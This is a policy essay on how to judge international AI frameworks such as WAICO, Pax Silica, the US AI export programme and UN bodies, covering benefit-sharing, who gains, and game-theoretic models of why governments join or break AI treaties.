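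Money is the most flexible thing to share, but promises to share it are easy to drop. OpenAI originally capped its investors' returns, with anything above the cap going to a non-profit. Dennis and colleagues note that by early 2025 it was reportedly planning to move away from this model to attract investors. Governments have a poor record too. The UN has long asked rich countries to give 0.7% of national income in aid, but in 2023 only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded that.

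### China's 5,000 training places

China's offer of training is a good test case because it includes a number. At the opening of the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi promised developing countries "5,000 opportunities in AI training and seminar programs" over five years (Xi, 2026, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*). He gave no budget, list of countries or minimum course length, so a two-day seminar and a year at a university would each count as one opportunity.

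The promise works out at 1,000 places a year. Fortune (2026) reported that 29 countries had signed the WAICO agreement with China. If only those countries shared the places equally, each would get about 34 a year. If the 92 poorer economies that COVAX's donor fund covered shared them instead, each would get about 11. Eleven well-chosen officials could make a real difference to a small country's new AI regulator, but the effect would not be visible in its harvests or exam results, so those are the wrong measures to use.

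To show whether the training was delivered, China or an outside reviewer would have to publish the number of places filled each year, the hours of teaching, and the trainees' countries and employers. Some of these places might have existed anyway, since China had published an AI capacity-building plan before the speech. The fair baseline is therefore the number of foreigners China was already training in 2025.

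Use is harder to measure because keen and able people are the most likely to apply. A lottery would solve this. Suppose 2,000 qualified people apply for 1,000 training places and the organisers draw names. A year later, 400 of those who got a place have introduced an AI system in their offices, and so have 300 of those who didn't. The training then accounts for about 100 of the 400. Organisers who dislike lotteries could let half the applicants start a year later and compare the two groups before the second one begins.

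Reviewers should also find out where the trainees live two years later. Dennis and colleagues cite a report that in 2022 only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India had stayed there. Foreign training could make such losses worse if graduates find better jobs abroad.

Evaluators can look for improvements in people's lives only after that, and they will have to look close to the trainee's own work. For example, if a hospital manager learned to use AI for scheduling, they could check whether patients waited fewer days than at similar hospitals. A few dozen such comparisons, chosen before the results were known, would be much better evidence than 5,000 certificates.

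In the same sentence, Xi also promised that China will "enable 30 countries" to use MAZU, its AI-powered weather warning system. This would be easier to test because it is closer to a promise of use than of resources, and the outcome is fairly easy to see. Reviewers could record how many hours of warning people got before each storm or flood, how often warnings were false alarms, and how many people moved to safety. They would then compare these figures with what the country's existing forecasts would have achieved, ideally by running both systems side by side for a season.

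### American, European and UN offers

The best-known American offer is the State Department's Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI, which in 2024 pledged $100 million for training and wider access to AI in developing countries. By one estimate, that is about half of what Google spent on the computing power to train a single model, Gemini Ultra. A different administration has since taken over, so the first thing to find out is how much of the pledge was paid. The American and Chinese pledges can't be compared until both governments publish what they spent and how many people they trained. Judging Pax Silica's planned school with Stanford will likewise require knowing how many students come from each member country and how many of them then find work in advanced manufacturing.

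The figure for an older American programme comes closer to measuring delivery. Between January 2020 and September 2023, the US Export-Import Bank authorised nearly $8 million in financing to help other countries buy American AI. That is about $2 million a year for the whole world, and it is closer to sales support than to aid because it mostly helps buyers pay for American products.

In 2023, Britain joined Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and African partners in committing £80 million to AI for development in Africa. This promise needs the same evidence as the Chinese one, from money paid out to results in particular clinics, schools and farms. The European Union has funded shared supercomputers, but Dennis and colleagues warn that public computing schemes are mostly in rich countries and may widen the gap. The share of computing hours that went to users in low- and middle-income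 countries would help to show whether the European machines are an exception.

The UN's plans are at an earlier stage. The General Assembly has adopted a resolution on AI capacity-building by consensus, and Secretary-General António Guterres has called for a global fund for AI. The resolution provides no money, and the call for a fund doesn't commit anyone to contribute. The UN has an advantage over a national sponsor because it has no AI industry of its own to promote. But a UN fund would depend on many of the same governments that have missed the aid target for decades.

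### Which benefits are safe to spread

Some ways of spreading AI's benefits carry little danger. Dennis and colleagues think governments could start immediately on digital infrastructure and on narrow applications for health, farming and public services. A mobile mast brings a village many benefits besides AI, and software that recognises crop disease or issues weather warnings is of little use to a terrorist. But even a narrow application may be dangerous. Software that only designs proteins might help someone design a toxin.

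Sharing is riskiest when it involves very capable general models, or the computing power and know-how to build them. These models could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons, and the damage might be worst in poorer countries, which have less money to prepare. Having more developers at the frontier could also increase the pressure to skip safety tests to release first. But some kinds of sharing reduce danger. AI that finds and fixes security flaws in software protects the country that receives it and its neighbours, since attacks spread across borders.

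An assessor would judge each case by how much risk the sharing adds. Giving a university in Ghana access to a model hardly changes the risk if criminals can already download an equally capable one. Publishing the first freely available model with that capability changes the risk a lot and can't be undone. The assessor would have to repeat this comparison regularly, because open models keep improving.

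Developers can also offer a model over the internet without releasing its files. They can then refuse dangerous requests, watch for misuse and cut off users who abuse the model. But *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) points out that companies that restrict access to stop rivals from imitating their models may also stop outsiders from building socially valuable uses. For example, a linguist who wants to adapt a model to a language with few speakers may need deeper access than the company allows.

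Rented computing power raises a similar problem. A cloud provider can check whether a customer seems to be training a dangerous model and cut off the customer's access, which is hard to do with chips held in another country. But the provider's government could also have a hospital system cut off because its country voted against that government's wishes at the UN. The recipient has good reason to worry about this even if the sponsor's concern for safety is sincere.

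## Testing whether a framework favours the major powers

A framework can make AI safer and spread useful applications while the United States and China still take most of the gains. Critics who call their share disproportionate need to say what it should be in proportion to, because the same share can be disproportionate by one baseline and not by another.

In an invented example, AI brings the two major powers 75 units of benefit and everyone else 15 without a framework. With the framework, the major powers get 84 and everyone else gets 36.

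| Baseline | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of world population | The major powers have about 21% of the people and 70% of the gains (84 of 120) | Does the world share AI's gains equally? |
| The world without the framework | Their share falls from 83% (75 of 90) to 70% | Does the framework narrow the gap? |
| The added gains alone | They get 9 of the 30 extra units, or 30% | Who benefits from the framework itself? |

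A critic of the framework could correctly cite the 70%, and a defender the 30%. The 70% mostly reflects advantages that the major powers already had, so it is a poor reason to blame the framework, though it may be a good reason to want a more ambitious one. The 30% is only a partial defence, because it is still more than the major powers' share of the population. The average American or Chinese person gains about 1.6 times as much from the framework as the average person elsewhere.

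Counting costs can change the verdict again. Suppose the framework costs 10 units to run and the major powers pay 80% of that. Their gain falls from 9 units to 1, while everyone else's falls from 21 to 19. The major powers now receive only 5% of the net gain, and a critic in Washington or Beijing could complain that the framework favours the others. If the total cost rose above 11.25 units, the major powers would pay more than they gained and would do better to leave. This matters to poorer members too, because a framework that leaves its main funders worse off may not last.

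A government deciding whether to join should subtract its own costs from its own added gains and compare the result with the best realistic alternative. If a rival proposal would bring everyone else 45 units, 36 is disappointing, even though it is much better than 15. But the rival proposal only counts if somebody would agree to it and pay for it.

A group's total benefits can rise even when some countries in it lose. Suppose "everyone else" consists of members, whose benefits rise from 10 units to 34, and outsiders, whose benefits fall from 5 to 2. The group gains 21 units, but the outsiders would have been better off without the framework. Adding the major powers' benefits together also hides differences between them, because China sponsors WAICO, the United States sponsors Pax Silica, and each stays outside the other's framework. For these two frameworks, an assessor should compare the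 sponsor with the other members, and then check what happens to outsiders.

### Nine questions about control

Nobody can measure units like these for a framework only a few months old. But its rules and contracts appear before its results, and they show who will be able to decide where the gains go.

| Question | Where to find the answer |
|---|---|
| Who drafted it? | The sponsor's first draft, set beside the text that governments signed |
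| Who votes? | The article on decisions, then the voting record |
| Who pays? | The scale of contributions and the audited accounts |
| Who hosts it? | The headquarters agreement, especially on visas and legal immunity |
| Who staffs it? | The rule for appointing the head, and a list of senior staff by nationality |
| Who bears the obligations? | The operative articles, and a list of the laws or business practices that each member would have to change |
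| Whose companies sell? | Contracts by value and by the supplier's home country |
| Whose technical standards apply? | Tender documents, and any standards that the members adopt |
| What does leaving cost? | The withdrawal article, and an estimate of the price of replacing the sponsor's technology |

Some of the answers can show both a burden and a source of influence. Paying most of the budget is expensive, but it also lets the sponsor threaten to stop paying. Hosting costs money too, but it gives the host some control over who attends. In 1988, for example, the United States refused a visa to the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat, and the UN General Assembly moved its debate from New York to Geneva so that he could speak.

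How much power a share of the votes gives a country depends on the rule for reaching a decision. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* describes one organisation in which the European Union has 45% of the votes and no other member has more than 10%. Many of its decisions need unanimity, so even the smallest member can block them. In the International Monetary Fund, the United States has only about 16.5% of the votes, but it can block the most important decisions alone because they need 85%.

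### What WAICO's founding agreement provides

Reports differ on whether outsiders can look up these terms for WAICO, the organisation that China sponsors. In *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), published by the Slovak research institute CEIAS, research fellow Veronika Blablová wrote in early August that little was known about how WAICO would work or who would fund it. But later that month Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, discussed the agreement's articles on funding and withdrawal by number. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, summarises WAICO's structure in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* and lists an online copy of the agreement among its sources.

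So the terms are public, but Blablová's complaint still applies to matters that a founding treaty usually leaves open, such as the size of the first budget. Official announcements may have added to the confusion, because they mostly describe WAICO's aims. The Standing Committee of China's National People's Congress (2026) ratified the agreement on 6 November in a one-sentence decision that doesn't reproduce the text.

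China proposed the organisation in July 2025, and the first 29 governments signed the agreement to establish it less than a year later. The agreement's wording suggests that Chinese diplomats wrote most of it. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says in *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026) that the agreement upholds "extensive consultation, joint contribution and shared benefits", a phrase China has used for years to describe the Belt and Road, its programme of infrastructure projects abroad. *More Countries Welcome to Join the World AI Cooperation Organization* (Cao and Sun, 2026) reports that a ministry spokesman used the phrase again in November to describe China's own policy. An assessor would need the earlier drafts to find out what the other governments changed.

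A Council takes WAICO's decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. The Council can also admit observers and set up working groups. Sun and Zhou (2026) report in *World AI Cooperation Organization to Focus on Three Areas of Work* that the agreement includes a decision-making procedure and that members are to respect "sovereign equality". That phrase suggests one vote per country, but neither their article nor SESEC's gives the voting rule, so an assessor has to take it from the agreement. If all 38 founding members have one vote each and a simple majority decides, 20 of them can outvote China. If the Council works by consensus, any member can block a decision, whether it is China or a small country such as Lesotho.

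Article 9 covers funding, and members owe annual contributions to the budget. The important figure is China's share, including contributions in kind such as the building in Shanghai. A large share would be generous, but it would also make the other members reluctant to annoy China. They would be more independent if no country paid more than, say, a third.

SESEC reports that the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) has yet to settle its leadership, and in November China was still working to get the organisation running. China also seems to keep the official record of who has joined. *Agreement on Creating the World AI Cooperation Organization Accepted* (Kazakov, 2026) reports that the Russian government accepted the agreement on 18 November and told its foreign ministry to notify Beijing. Keeping this record is clerical work and gives China little power. The choice of a secretary-general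 and department heads will matter much more.

WAICO's obligations look light. Sun and Zhou write that membership doesn't affect a country's cooperation with others or place unnecessary constraints on its AI development. This protects small members from having to choose a side, but it also benefits China, since none of the functions in SESEC's summary would require a Chinese developer to test a model or delay a release. That gives some support to the specialists who called WAICO an optics exercise in July.

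China may gain most from sales. One of WAICO's three priorities is a platform that matches countries' needs with suppliers, and SESEC notes that most members have limited technology of their own, so Chinese companies will probably win much of the business. But their profits may be small. Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the French bank Natixis and another expert CEIAS asked, points out that Chinese laboratories give away open-weight models and undercut each other on price. China might still gain many users and a good deal of influence.

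WAICO's main functions also include harmonising technical standards, according to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) by the RCC, a communications body of mostly post-Soviet states. A clinic in Zambia could buy compatible software from many countries if members adopt standards from global bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization, but only Chinese software if they adopt specifications that no other products meet. SESEC considers it an open question whether WAICO will lead to real pluralism or to Chinese standards in practice.

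The formal terms for leaving are easy to meet. Under Article 17, a member must give at least a year's written notice and pay the contributions it still owes, as is usual for an international organisation. The greater difficulty would come from technology that a country has built into its hospitals or ministries, and no withdrawal article covers that.

### The arguments over WAICO

China's main argument is about representation. *In Global AI Governance, Action Is What Counts* (2026), an editorial in the Chinese state newspaper Economic Daily, says that AI is advancing quickly, that its rules are fragmented and far behind, and that developing countries have far too small a part in writing them. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, made a similar point at WAICO's launch, where Xinhua reported him saying that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies".

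The complaint about representation is fair, since most countries have little influence over frontier developers. SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that WAICO's first 37 members account for nearly half of the world's territory and population, although China alone has about a sixth of the world's people. But a seat on WAICO's Council gives Kenya no say over a laboratory in California, and would give it a say over one in Hangzhou only if the Council could require something of China. So far there is little sign that it can. The UN's Global Dialogue already offers every country a seat, so WAICO has to offer something more. China offers practical help, including training and shared research.

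Critics reply that this help will make countries dependent on China. In *China's Pivot on Global AI*, an essay for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, Basu (2026) notes that companies such as Huawei already hold critical positions in the AI infrastructure of several countries in Asia, Africa and Latin America. Basu thinks this gives Beijing leverage over how those countries use the technology, and mentions allegations that China has used hidden access to spy. But Basu accepts that Chinese technology is often cheaper and quicker to install than Western technology. A country that would otherwise have no data centre may reasonably accept some dependence to get one.

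Another worry is that WAICO will spread state-centred norms, which put a government's control over information ahead of individual liberties. Basu expects China to build agreement among the members first and then coordinate their positions at the UN. Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, an organisation that defends free expression, told CEIAS that WAICO can matter without replacing other forums. By training officials and bringing governments together, it could gradually change what they regard as good practice.

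Governments from Iran to India now shut down networks or block content, but in recounting the internet's history, Basu attributes the spread of these controls mainly to domestic politics rather than to imitation of China. So a WAICO member that censors chatbots in 2028 might have done so without joining, and researchers would need to compare it with non-members that had similar laws and UN voting records in 2025. They could also read the training materials and check whether new AI laws borrow wording from Chinese ones.

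Basu also wrote in May that developing countries had not backed the institutions Beijing was proposing. Dozens of them have since joined WAICO, so that claim is out of date. The essay's broader point, that these countries use Chinese products selectively without adopting the politics behind them, may still be right, since joining required little of them.

Blablová expects Chinese norms to spread more through infrastructure and models than through documents. Basu gives the example of a Chinese model that might refuse to discuss the right to protest wherever people use it. Users can retrain an open-weight model to remove such refusals. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, that it had retrained to answer questions the original avoided. Retraining takes skilled engineers, whom many WAICO members lack, so teaching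 these skills could make them less dependent. However, a ministry that uses a model on a Chinese company's servers can't retrain it unless the company allows it.

Blablová also sees a possible safety benefit. Studies have found that users can get past the safeguards of some leading Chinese models more easily than those of comparable Western ones. If WAICO led Chinese developers to test their models more rigorously, people in every country that uses them would benefit, and China would bear most of the cost. Under the calculation in the invented example, that would count strongly in WAICO's favour.

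### Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration

The same nine questions give a less complete picture of Pax Silica, the American supply-chain group, because declarations and individual projects leave more to private negotiation than a treaty does. The State Department launched the group and an American official runs it, so the United States does much of the drafting, hosting and staffing. A declaration doesn't need a voting rule, since each country can refuse to sign.

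The San Francisco Declaration of November 2026 offers a small test of that freedom. Ten governments signed it, although Pax Silica already had 24 signatories in June. The invitation list would show why the others didn't sign. If they saw the text and declined, partners can evidently say no to Washington, but if Washington never invited them, it decides who takes part.

The United States argues for Pax Silica on the grounds that advanced AI depends on a few suppliers, and that a hostile government could cut off supplies. Recent events give this some support. In April 2025 China began to require export licences for several rare earth metals, and some car factories abroad stopped production because they ran out of magnets made with them. Partners with several sources of minerals and chips would be harder to pressure, and they would benefit from that even if the United States benefited more.

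Chinese critics object to exclusive frameworks. The Zhongjiao Open Source Innovation Research Institute, as summarised in *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai*, contrasts WAICO with an American approach of export controls, small exclusive groups and technology blocs. Official Chinese commentary on the San Francisco Declaration made much the same complaint.

The description is partly right, because Pax Silica reserves benefits for its partners, as any club does. But that alone doesn't show that the partners get a bad deal, and Kazakhstan's membership of both groups shows that joining one doesn't rule out joining the other. The United States also began its broad controls on advanced chips for China in October 2022, more than three years before Pax Silica existed. Critics can blame the group for harm to outsiders only where it led governments to adopt restrictions they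 otherwise wouldn't have.

The obligations could burden some partners more than others. South Korea signed at the start, and its two big memory-chip makers, Samsung and SK Hynix, have factories in China. If the declaration's language on unauthorised technology transfer led to new export rules, those companies could lose a lot of business, while a partner that mines lithium might lose none. American chip designers would lose Chinese customers too, so an assessor would need to compare each country's estimated lost sales with the investment it receives.

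Panama's cargo-tracking project is the easiest place to check who sells the equipment and whose standards apply. The contract would show how much of the American grant goes to American suppliers, whether Panama can connect equipment from other countries, and who owns the shipping data. Terms that favour American companies would not be improper in themselves, since donors often tie aid to their own companies. But if Panama could not change suppliers without replacing the whole system, the grant would be worth less to Panama than its stated value.

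A country that leaves Pax Silica could lose access to technology even if no clause imposes a penalty, because the United States controls access to so much of it. The partners that asked for reassurance after Washington held up Fable 5 seem to have understood this. A written guarantee of access that Washington could not withdraw over an unrelated dispute would address much of their concern.

### The American AI export programme

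The American AI Exports Program is more openly commercial. President Trump created it in July 2025 with an executive order, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*. Groups of companies propose "full-stack" packages, which combine chips, data centres, models, security measures and applications, and name the countries where they want to sell them. The Commerce Department selects proposals, which federal agencies can then support with loans, guarantees and other help.

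Most of the nine questions are therefore easy to answer. The American government wrote the rules without other countries, and it chooses the packages. Foreign governments have no vote, though they can refuse to buy. American companies lead the sales. The customer pays for the product, and American taxpayers carry part of the financial risk.

American officials state their purpose openly. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, said at the New Delhi AI summit in February 2026 that "we want to make sure the world uses the American AI stack", as Basu reports. Officials also argue that buyers get excellent technology and become less dependent on America's adversaries. This argument has some merit, since a government that compares several offers and picks the American one presumably expects to gain from it.

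A package can still be a bad bargain if the buyer can't replace parts of it later. The worry about Huawei applies here too, because a country that gets its chips, cloud services and models from one American group gives Washington several ways to put pressure on it. Basu, who is harshly critical of Chinese aims, also calls the Trump administration's approach "unpredictable mercantilism". Blablová cites the short period when foreigners needed export licences to use Anthropic's models, and suggests that such changes could make China look like the more reliable partner.

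China's charge of bloc-building is harder to judge here than whether the programme creates dependence. The order's stated aim is to reduce reliance on adversaries' technology, so it is designed to displace Chinese suppliers. The important question for a buyer, though, is whether the contract forbids Chinese or European components or only subsidises American ones. A subsidy adds an option, whereas a buyer who accepts a ban gives up other suppliers and should ask for a much lower price in return.

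### Why the UN bodies look fairer

The UN's Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue do well on most of the nine questions. The General Assembly created both by resolution in August 2025. *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning of the Independent International Scientific Panel* (UN General Assembly, 2025), the resolution, limits each nationality to two of the panel's 40 members, so the United States and China can hold at most a tenth of the seats between them. The Dialogue moves from Geneva to New York in 2027.

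Governments with different interests welcomed the arrangement. Pan (2025) reports in *UN General Assembly Adopts Resolution Creating New Mechanisms for Global AI Governance* that Iraq, speaking for the main group of developing countries and China, asked that developing countries take a full part in shaping the rules. Denmark, speaking for the European Union, expected the new bodies to help those countries in particular build their abilities.

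The major powers also pay a large part of the UN's general costs. The UN currently bills the United States for 22% of its regular budget and China for about 20%. Their combined share of the budget is about twice their combined share of the world's population.

But the UN bodies also look fair because they have few benefits or burdens to distribute. They sell nothing and impose no rules on developers, and a government that dislikes the Dialogue can send a junior diplomat. The two major powers hold about 1% of the seats in the General Assembly but roughly 90% of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers. Equal seats let other countries object to how the major powers use those machines, but don't let them change it.

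### What evidence would settle it

| Framework | Evidence in its favour | Evidence against it | Too early to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO | The Council adopts a proposal that China opposed; the matching platform brings in suppliers from many countries | Chinese nationals hold most senior posts; members adopt standards that only Chinese products meet | Staffing, budget shares, contracts, standards |
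| Pax Silica | Partners rewrite American drafts and keep their access to chips and models after a dispute | Washington uses that access to win unrelated concessions; partners lose more trade than they gain in investment | The cost of new restrictions to each partner; control of data from the projects |
| American AI export programme | Buyers can replace one part of a package and keep the rest | Contracts forbid other suppliers, or Washington suspends a service that a buyer has paid for | Whether buyers end up with better services than rival offers would have brought |
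| UN bodies | The panel publishes findings that embarrass both major powers; proposals from poorer countries change what developers do | A major power blocks inconvenient findings, or ignores every common approach | Influence on national rules |

Figures for contracts and posts need a baseline too. If Chinese companies' share of the AI contracts in WAICO's member countries rose from 40% in 2025 to 70% in 2028, WAICO might have helped them considerably. The assessor should also check whether the members got better or cheaper services. Buyers could make this check much easier by publishing the losing bids, with each bidder's price and country.

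## Predicting whether a given government will join

A government may stay out of a framework that it believes would make everybody safer, because it can free ride. To predict its choice, an analyst has to compare what the country would get as a member and as an outsider. The economist Scott Barrett worked out how to do this for environmental treaties in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), and gave a simpler version in *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998). Nobody can force a sovereign country to sign a treaty, so in Barrett's theory a treaty lasts only if each member does better by staying in.

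### Why the fifth country stays out

In a simple model, ten identical countries can join a treaty against a shared danger. Each member loses c by doing its part, and its effort gives every country, including itself, a benefit b. If c is 3.5 and b is 1, no country would act alone, because it would lose 3.5 to gain 1. If all ten acted, each would gain 10 and lose 3.5, leaving it 6.5 better off.

Four countries can sustain a treaty. Each gets 4 and gives up 3.5, so it gains 0.5. If one left, the other three would each get 3 and still give up 3.5, so they would leave too. The country that left first would then gain nothing instead of 0.5, so it stays.

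A fifth country gets 4 by staying out. If it joined, it would get 5 and pay 3.5, leaving 1.5, so it stays out, and so do the rest. Economists call such an agreement internally stable, because no member would gain by leaving, and externally stable, because no outsider would gain by joining (*Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation*, 2026). In this version of the theory, the stable number of members is the smallest whole number above c/b.

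The four members gain 2 units in total and the six outsiders gain 24, so the world gets 26 of a possible 65. The ten governments might try to do better by agreeing that everyone will quit if anyone leaves. But if one left, the other nine would still gain 5.5 each by staying, so they wouldn't want to quit, and the country thinking of leaving would know that. Barrett therefore counts only threats that the remaining members would still want to carry out after a country had left.

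His most discouraging result is that treaties attract the most members when there is the least to gain. Suppose the cost were 8.5 instead of 3.5. Nine of the ten countries would join, since the treaty would collapse if any of the nine left. But full cooperation would be worth only 15 units in total, down from 65. A long list of members is therefore weak evidence that a framework does much good.

Real countries aren't identical, and the United States and China may currently be the only two whose restraint would reduce the danger from frontier AI. Barrett finds that two countries can always sustain full cooperation in this model, because neither can leave the work to the other. So free riding by the United States or China may be less of an obstacle than the rivalry between them.

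### Adding a members-only benefit and a suspicion

If members also get a benefit s that outsiders can't have, such as access to chips, joining is worth 1.5 + s to the fifth country. Staying out is still worth 4, so it joins if s is more than 2.5. In general, a country joins when b + s exceeds c. This doesn't depend on how many countries have already joined, so all ten join once s passes 2.5. *Earth stewardship* describes a similar proposal for the climate by the economist William Nordhaus, in which countries that cut emissions would give each other trade benefits that outsiders couldn't get.

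A small benefit can reduce membership. If s is 1, three members each gain 0.5 (3 + 1 − 3.5), so the treaty is worthwhile for them without a fourth. The fourth can then leave without causing a collapse, and membership falls from four to three. Real governments don't calculate this finely, but a sponsor that offers half the necessary benefit may not attract half the countries.

The last factor is distrust. Let q be the government's estimate of the probability that the sponsor will use the framework against its country, and L the loss if that happens. The government now joins only if b + s − qL exceeds c. With s at 3 and L at 5, it joins only if q is below 10%.

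| Members-only benefit (s) | Highest tolerable suspicion if L = 5 | Highest tolerable suspicion if L = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Stays out even at 0% | Stays out even at 0% |
| 3 | 10% | 5% |
| 4 | 30% | 15% |
| 5 | 50% | 25% |

A government may refuse to join even if it thinks the sponsor is probably acting in good faith. In the row for s = 3, it can be 85% sure of this and still refuse. Suppose the true risk of bad faith is 4%, which four members know, while the other six governments put it at 15%. Joining would leave each of those six 0.3 better off on average, but each expects to lose 0.25 and stays out. They get 4 each, but would have averaged 9.3 if all ten had joined. A framework that looks self-serving can therefore put countries off even though the average country would gain from it. But a sponsor with enough to offer can also attract governments that half expect to regret joining.

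An analyst can use the rules on voting, staffing and contracts to help estimate q, and what a country would lose by leaving to help estimate L. Governments may also distrust the technology. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, discuss fitting AI chips with a small processor that could prove to other countries how the chips' owner had used them. A government might fear that whoever designed the processor had hidden a back door in it. Aarne and Petrie mention speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. One answer is for rival blocs to build a processor each and put every chip under the control of both. Aarne and Petrie suggest that this might raise the cost of the security measures from, say, 5% of the chip's cost to 10%. The members would be accepting a higher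 c to get a lower q.

### Gains compared with a rival's

The calculation so far assumes that a government cares only about what its own country gets. Joseph Grieco challenged that assumption in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, a 1988 essay that became a standard statement of the realist view. Realists think that states must look after their own survival because no authority stands above them. A state therefore worries that its partners will cheat, and that a partner who gains more than it does will be a stronger opponent later.

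In a simple model, a country can refuse a deal that benefits it because its partner would gain more. Let V be the country's own gain, W its partner's gain, and k how much the country minds falling behind. The deal is then worth V − k(W − V) to the country. If the country gains 3 and its partner gains 5, the deal is worth 3 − 2k, so the country prefers no deal whenever k is above 1.5.

The political scientist Duncan Snidal accepted that this can block cooperation between two countries, but replied that the problem generally weakens as the number of countries grows. Suppose the same two countries are among ten equal rivals. The country that gains 3 falls behind its partner by 2, but moves ahead of the other eight by 3. Its nine rivals gain an average of about 0.6, so if it compares itself with that average, the deal improves its position.

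*Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases* (Mosher, 2003) argues that this result depends on two unstated assumptions and that both are inaccurate. Another weakness is that the arithmetic above treats all nine rivals alike. A government that fears one of them in particular won't take much comfort from pulling ahead of the other eight.

The United States and China are each other's main competitors, so each cares whether a deal would help the other more, and another forty signatories wouldn't change that. This concern about relative gains is a serious obstacle to agreement between them, especially on chips and on any pause that would change who is ahead.

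Most other governments worry much less about whether another country gains more from a framework than they do. Kenya, for example, loses little if the United States gains more. An analyst predicting Kenya's choice should spend more time on the drawbacks and benefits of membership and on how much its government trusts the sponsor. But a government might still object to a framework that put a large data centre in a hostile neighbour's territory.

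### The leader's choice in a two-country race

Aarne and Petrie analyse the major powers' choice as a game between two countries. They imagine a treaty that the guarantee processors would help to verify or enforce, and use four quantities:

- U(C) is the value to a country of both sides keeping to the treaty, which they set at 1.
- U(W) is the value of winning the AI race without a catastrophe.
- P(doom) is the probability that an uncontrolled race ends in catastrophe.
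- P(W | D) is the probability that a country wins the race if it is the first to break the treaty.

Keeping the treaty is worth 1 to a country, and losing the race or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. The expected value of breaking the treaty is therefore U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W | D), where U(W) is the value of winning, P(doom) is the probability of catastrophe, and P(W | D) is the probability of winning after breaking the treaty. The treaty is stable as long as this expected value is less than 1. If U(W) is 1.5 and P(doom) is 0.1, a country gains by breaking the treaty only if P(W | D) is above 74%. If inspectors detect cheating quickly, P(W | D) stays near 50%, and the expected value of cheating is only about 0.68.

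Joining the treaty is a similar choice, except that one country may already be ahead. Aarne and Petrie write that joining may still make sense for a leader with an 80% chance of winning, given plausible values. It doesn't with the values in their own example, where winning is worth 1.5, the treaty is worth 1, and the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 90%. Racing is then worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08, slightly more than the treaty. This leader would join if it put the chance of catastrophe above about 17% or valued winning at less than about 1.39. So their claim can be right, but a small change in the assumptions reverses the prediction.

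The country behind has a much easier decision, because it can expect only 0.27 from racing and 1 from the treaty. Aarne and Petrie suggest that it could offer the leader concessions, which in this example would need to be worth only a little more than 0.08 to the leader.

A high enough chance of catastrophe would make the lead irrelevant. If U(W) is 1.5 and P(doom) is above 33%, racing is a bad bet even for a country that is certain to win. (The report gives this threshold as 1/U(W), which would be 67%, but the formula for breaking the treaty implies 1 − 1/U(W).)

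The inputs are much less certain than the arithmetic. Aarne and Petrie estimate that a state valuing land and resources in proportion to their quantity would put U(W) between 2 and 10. Even at 2, a state does better by breaking the treaty once its chance of winning passes 56%. Their figure for P(doom) starts from a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, in which the median answer was at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. They raise this to 10% because they are interested in a world without coordination. They concede that most states would rather lose to a rival than be wiped out by AI, and counting that difference would make racing more attractive.

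It isn't clear whether the leading country or the one behind is more likely to refuse. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human abilities in virtually all economically relevant fields. In this game, caution slows a country down without taking it out of the race. For some parameter values, the leader pauses because it will probably win anyway, while the country behind keeps racing because it sees a small chance to overtake. In Aarne and Petrie's game, by contrast, joining requires the leader to give up a likely victory for an equal agreement, so the leader is the one tempted to stay out.

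Roussel and colleagues also find that racing is most tempting when the two countries are nearly level. A pause becomes attractive to both once they think losing control of the technology would do enough harm. Governments act on their own estimate of that harm, accurate or not, so predicting whether Beijing will agree to a pause requires finding out how much harm Chinese officials expect.

Verification adds a burden that can grow over time. In a worked example from *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), each country gains 1.5 from a joint pause compared with a race, and joins only if its monitoring burden is smaller than that. The burden starts at about 0.86. But computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a country that cheated could catch up faster, and inspectors would have to work harder to detect the cheating in time. After about 19 months the burden passes 1.5, and both countries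 would rather race. If monitoring were twice as burdensome, they would never start the pause.

Gan says there is no evidence on how much countries value survival and control, so the 19 months shouldn't be read as a forecast. But the mechanism is plausible, and it means a government might sign a pause in 2027 and refuse to renew it in 2029 even if its aims and the visible gap between the two countries had not changed.

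### Where the calculation goes wrong

All these models treat a government as a single decision-maker. In practice, a foreign ministry may want the diplomatic credit for signing while a finance ministry doesn't want to pay. Two or three chipmakers that can lobby hard may bear the costs, while the benefits may go to millions of people who have never heard of the framework. The United States signed the Kyoto Protocol on climate change in 1998 but never ratified it. An analyst should therefore find out who would bear the costs and whether they could block ratification.

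The values are also guesses, even when they are given to a decimal place. It usually helps to work out the break-even value and judge which side of it the government is probably on. In the example with s = 3, nobody can tell whether a foreign ministry puts the risk of betrayal at 6% or 8%, but it would join in either case. If reasonable guesses run from 5% to 20%, though, they fall on both sides of the break-even value, and the model can't be used to predict what the government will do.

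Reputation and pressure can also change whether a government joins. Suppose a government expects 1 unit of goodwill from joining. With s at 3 and L at 5, it would tolerate a 30% risk of betrayal rather than 10%. If, instead, the sponsor's rival threatened to punish members and the country expected to lose 1 unit as a result, it would stay out even if it trusted the sponsor completely. Both effects are hard to observe from outside, since governments rarely announce that they signed under pressure.

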